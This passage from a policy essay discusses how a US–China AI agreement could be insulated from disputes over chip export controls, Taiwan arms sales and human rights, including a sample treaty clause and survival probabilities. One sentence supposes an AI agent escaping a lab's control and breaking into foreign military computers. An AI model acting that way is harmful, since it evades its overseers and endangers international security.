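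The opposite approach is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. One problem is that the United States could not take the chips back after delivering them, but China could break its promises at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, rejects this exchange and also thinks a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

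Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, also quoted by Domino Theory, thinks Washington should consider the trade. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says they did not stop China from building powerful AI. His proposal would give Beijing what its delegates asked for in Geneva in 2024.

Some Chinese researchers doubt that anyone can judge the safety talks apart from chips. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides’ sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They expect gradual, technical consultations on chips and do not ask Beijing to refuse safety talks until Washington relaxes its chip controls. Chip access is therefore a parallel demand, but an American official who calls the subjects separate should expect his Chinese counterpart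 to keep raising it.

The Fudan researchers also give reasons to think offering chips would gain the United States less than Mallaby hopes. US rules from January 2026 require sellers to pay the government part of their revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing, which increased Chinese fears of tampering. Chinese chips made up more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, but McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Both figures could be right, since China could supply two-fifths of its own market and still have far less computing power than the United States.

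### A channel outside the trade talks

The September talks in New York covered both trade and AI, but US trade representative Jamieson Greer said they excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). So American officials can keep a subject off the agenda without setting up a new channel. The two governments also used their economic consultations to prepare the next AI round, scheduled for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

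The November 16 chip rule showed the weakness of this arrangement. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that they know an overseas data centre will use to provide large-scale computing to Chinese companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury therefore helped direct a new chip restriction while he was preparing AI talks that were supposed to exclude chips.

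According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China allowed exports of critical minerals to the United States. If Beijing sees the truce that way, chips are already part of a wider deal, whatever the agenda of the AI meetings.

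Technical agencies could run the talks instead. Their officials would have no tariffs or chip licences to offer, and they could go on meeting if the trade talks broke down. But the Geneva talks had their own channel and still turned to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this on the mismatch between American specialists and Chinese diplomats, and want each government to send senior officials and specialists together. Specialists alone might struggle to get their superiors to make a decision, or even to set a date for the next meeting.

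A mixed arrangement might work better, with Bessent and He Lifeng still leading the dialogue and technical offices running the incident channel under standing instructions. Duty officers could then answer a warning without either man's permission, even if the trade truce had collapsed.

### Parallel action to reassure Congress

A president can also act on Taiwan and human rights outside the agreement, so that members of Congress have less reason to attach demands to it. He could approve some of the weapons for Taiwan, sanction officials responsible for abuses in Xinjiang, or ask Xi to release named prisoners. Obama similarly imposed missile sanctions on Iran just after the nuclear deal took effect.

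This would matter most for an agreement that needed votes. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, said in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that Congress can complicate the administration's policy through hearings, investigations and oversight, but that Trump's own preferences would remain influential. For an incident channel, reassuring Congress would mostly help the administration avoid some hostile hearings.

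But actions that reassure Congress tend to anger Beijing. Chip controls have broad support in Congress and hurt China badly. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else "other than maybe Taiwan". Sanctions on a few officials in Xinjiang would hurt Beijing much less but would probably satisfy fewer members of Congress.

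The president would also have to explain these actions carefully. If he told senators that he would approve arms for Taiwan in return for their votes on the AI agreement, Xi would know that signing it had helped bring about the sale. The president would be safer justifying the weapons by Taiwan's needs alone, as the Taiwan Relations Act directs.

### Timing arms sales

A president could follow the usual practice of holding back arms sales just before a summit. After the Shenzhen meeting, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expected no announcement on the $14 billion package for at least another month. He said in Fakti.bg's *Expert* that it might come after the G20 summit and was "probably the most important issue to watch right now".

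Washington can protect an AI meeting by briefly delaying an arms sale to Taiwan. But if it does this before every meeting, Beijing can hold up the sale by scheduling more meetings. The AI talks would then depend on arms sales in practice, even if neither government had said so.

Trump could avoid this by approving the package a few weeks before signing an AI agreement. If Xi still signed, the two governments would have a precedent for keeping the two subjects separate. If Xi refused, Washington would at least find out before it relied on the agreement.

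The administration could also notify Congress of arms sales to Taiwan on fixed dates, such as every March and September. Beijing could then infer little about American intentions from a notification on the usual date, and a president who missed one would have to explain why. Washington and Taipei held yearly arms talks until 2001, when President George W. Bush ended them and began considering requests as they arose.

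Fixed dates for arms sales have drawbacks. Taiwan might have to wait months for something urgent unless the rules allowed exceptions, and Beijing could plan its protests around the dates. The president would also find it harder to use a sale as leverage, though that may not be a great loss. In August, observers thought Trump might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use the arms package to pressure Beijing, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026).

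### A sample clause

Governments sometimes sign an agreement that expressly leaves another dispute unchanged. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens a claim to territory in Antarctica. Britain and Argentina have overlapping claims there, and both stayed in the treaty when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

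An AI agreement could combine this kind of wording with a duty to keep the incident channel open:

> Nothing in this Agreement affects either Party's position on any matter other than artificial intelligence, and neither Party shall suspend its duties under this Agreement because of a dispute over such a matter. Each Party shall staff the incident channel at all hours and answer every message on it within two hours, including during a political or military crisis between the Parties.

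The clause does not name Taiwan, because naming it would require the two governments to agree on how to describe it. The drafters should probably also leave out the phrase "strategic stability", which both governments now use for their whole relationship. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Taiwan question bears directly on strategic stability. If the agreement named strategic stability as its purpose, Beijing could argue that a US arms sale to Taiwan had undermined that purpose.

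Suppose the two governments sign the agreement and Trump approves the $14 billion package a week later. The approval would not breach the agreement, because the first sentence leaves the American position on arms sales unchanged. Beijing could protest, sanction American weapons companies and hold military exercises around Taiwan without breaching it either. But if Beijing cancelled a testing meeting that the agreement required, and gave the arms sale as its reason, it would break its promise.

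Chinese officials could get around the clause by saying that the head of their delegation was ill, or by not replying when the Americans proposed a date. Setting the dates in the agreement would make such excuses harder to believe. They could also argue that the sale concerned AI. If the package included the automated command system that Taiwan wants, the sale might not count as a "matter other than artificial intelligence". The drafters could prevent that argument by listing the subjects the agreement covers and applying the clause to everything else.

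No court is likely to enforce the clause. If China suspended the agreement, Washington's obvious response would be to suspend it too, which would defeat the clause's purpose. The clause might still discourage suspension. When Beijing stopped talks in 2022 and 2024, it had not promised to continue them whatever happened over Taiwan. With the clause in place, suspending the agreement would break such a promise, and Chinese officials who valued the AI work could use that to argue for continuing. It is hard to say how much this would sway leaders angry about a record arms sale.

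The clause would bind Washington as well. Congress could still order the Treasury to stop attending meetings until Beijing freed Jimmy Lai, and American courts would follow the new law. But the United States would then be breaking the agreement, and a president could argue against such a bill on those grounds.

### Keeping the incident channel open

The second sentence of the clause deals with a different problem, that a channel may exist but nobody answers. China declined calls about the balloon in 2023 and refused a meeting of defence ministers in November 2024. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reports that the refused meeting was the first breakdown in those talks in a year. Refusing a ministerial meeting is an effective protest because newspapers report it. A junior officer's failure to acknowledge a technical warning would attract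 much less attention, so Beijing would gain less by ordering him not to reply. This is a reason to have duty officers run the incident channel.

The officers should also use it regularly. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Daily test messages would help build that habit and let each government know within a day if the other had stopped answering.

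The American proposal in September would not create such a habit by itself. According to Stanciuc, Bessent wanted the governments to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and months might pass without one. A lower threshold would give the officers more practice, but each government would have to reveal more of its laboratories' failures. The channel may not be working yet. VOA noted that Bessent did not say in his November 10 speech whether it was.

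Even a prompt answer might not help much in a Taiwan crisis. If an American laboratory lost control of an AI agent that then broke into Chinese military computers, Washington could use the channel to say it had not ordered an attack. Chinese officers might suspect the message was cover for a real attack. They would be more likely to believe it if they had already received accurate reports of smaller incidents.

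### Why separation gets harder with size

An incident channel requires little beyond contacts, a definition of an incident and a working line. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends incident reporting as one of the safer subjects for cooperation. Sharing safety techniques is riskier because they can also make AI more capable. For example, a test that measures how well a model can help with cyberattacks could also help a developer train it to carry them out. RAND also notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn from China's experience. The two governments could discuss incident reporting without mentioning Taiwan or chips.

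Shared rules on testing, an agreement of size (b), would cause more disputes, though mostly about AI itself. If developers had to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, the rule might restrict open-source models most, because a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open source. Beijing might therefore see the rule as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, even if it applied equally to both countries.

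Verifying limits on training would involve chips, and therefore export controls and Taiwan. Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to check such commitments by tracking computing power, so inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country could use. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress estimated that China would get nearly one-third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres inside China might have missed almost two-fifths of the total. To account for the rest, inspectors would need help from the countries that host the rented chips, and production records from the factories, mostly in Taiwan, that make new ones.

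The limit itself would also raise the question of export controls. If Washington and Beijing allowed each country the same total computing power, China would ask to buy enough chips to reach the limit. If they froze each country's present total, Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. Either limit would determine how many chips China could have, as export controls do now, so drafting could not remove this substantive linkage.

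Taiwan's role would be awkward even in peacetime. Beijing would object to treating Taipei as a government whose consent was needed, while Taipei would object if Washington and Beijing arranged inspections of its factories without it. Companies such as Nvidia could supply production records instead, or Taiwan could take part as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at APEC. But neither arrangement would help much in a blockade or war. The fighting could stop production of the chips that the inspectors were counting, or give one side control of the factories. A dispute over Taiwan would then also be a dispute about AI, and it would be unclear whether the sample clause still applied.

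For an agreement of this size, negotiators would probably do better to include chips openly and leave out arms sales, prisoners and ordinary tariffs. Some objections to "chips for safety" would also be weaker if inspectors could see where the chips were and what developers used them for, because Washington would no longer be selling them in return for an unchecked promise.

### The chance of surviving a Taiwan crisis

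An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much separation could help. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a Taiwan crisis each year, regardless of what happened the year before, and a crisis always ends the AI agreement. The agreement then has a 75% chance of surviving one year and about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of surviving four.

Now suppose the sample clause and the other measures save the agreement in three crises out of four. The agreement ends in a given year only if a crisis occurs and the separation fails. The probability of that is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. Its chance of surviving four years is 0.9375⁴, or about 77%. The table shows other cases.

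| Share of crises in which separation holds | Chance that a crisis ends the agreement in a given year | Chance of surviving four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 32% |
| One in four | 18.75% | 44% |
| Half | 12.5% | 59% |
| Three in four | 6.25% | 77% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

The agreement could also end for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. If those reasons add an independent 10% risk each year, the chance of surviving four years falls from 32% to 21% without separation, and from 77% to 51% with it. Separation still more than doubles the chance of survival, but only to about half.

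The calculation also counts an agreement as surviving if one side suspends it and later returns. That may be good enough for an exchange of testing methods, but if an incident channel closes for a year, a serious incident might happen during that time.

A supporter of linkage could object that separation makes a crisis more likely. If both leaders knew that a confrontation over Taiwan would destroy an AI agreement they valued, they might take more care to avoid one. If separation removed this restraint and raised the yearly risk of a crisis from 25% to 40%, but held in three out of four crises, the agreement would have a 66% chance of surviving four years. That is still much better than the 32% chance for a linked agreement at the lower risk. But a Taiwan crisis could lead to war between two nuclear powers, so the extra crises would be far worse than losing the agreement. The objection matters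 little for an incident channel, which neither government values enough to change its policy on Taiwan. It could matter for verified limits on training, if both governments had come to depend on them for their safety.

### Objections and replies

Even if an AI agreement leaves out human rights and nobody promises to stay silent about them, officials who need Chinese cooperation next month have a reason not to denounce Beijing this month. Brundage and Werner, who favour an AI deal, suggest that cooperation may become easier if the United States gives less priority to a liberal international order, which they say has caused friction over human rights and other subjects. Someone campaigning for Uyghur prisoners could reasonably answer that the deal would leave the prisoners worse off.

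American officials can limit this problem by having different people run the AI talks and speak about Xinjiang. The State Department can keep publishing its findings and Congress can hold hearings, as they did during Reagan's arms talks. The sample clause would allow all of this. A president who wanted to avoid the subject could also use the trade talks as an excuse, even without an AI agreement. But time at a summit is limited. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, and each subject they added left less time to discuss prisoners.

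The surveillance of Uyghurs is harder to set aside, because it is a use of AI. Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control, and an American negotiator could fairly ask whether that applies when a computer's recommendation helps put someone in a camp. If the two governments wrote general rules on the use of AI that left this surveillance out, they would be ignoring one of the best-known abuses of the technology.

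That is a good argument for including surveillance in a general agreement on how governments use AI. It is much weaker for an incident channel or a limit on training, which could prevent accidents whether or not the police in Xinjiang changed their methods. Those methods also do not depend on the most advanced models. Negotiators could state exactly what a narrower agreement covers in its title and scope, so that nobody could present it as approval of everything else. If they did propose a rule on policing, it could prohibit detaining anyone on a computer's recommendation alone. The rule would bind American police too, some of whom have arrested the wrong person after a mistaken facial recognition match. Beijing might still refuse, but it would have more trouble calling the proposal an attack on China.

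Critics may also fear that Trump will quietly trade away Taiwan's interests even if the AI agreement leaves them out. He could let arms sales lapse in return for Chinese cooperation without putting anything in writing. After the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing published its account of what he had said on Taiwan before the White House had issued one. Taiwanese shares closed 4.4% lower that day, according to Outlook India, though investors may have had other worries, such as the new chip rule. Taiwan's government said the island was a peripheral issue at most, and Cooper doubted that the two leaders had agreed on anything about it.

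A separate text cannot prevent a secret bargain, but Trump could also make one without an AI agreement. Fixed dates for arms sales would help expose such a bargain. A 1972 law also requires the administration to send Congress the text of international agreements and to put oral ones in writing. The law would cover a definite promise to Xi, but not a hint or an unexplained delay.

Congress could go further and require the president to certify that he had made no commitment on Taiwan in return for the AI agreement. Only the president could fail to meet this condition, since it would require nothing of Beijing. Xi would not have to make a concession or accept an American description of Chinese policy, as Soviet leaders had to in 1974.
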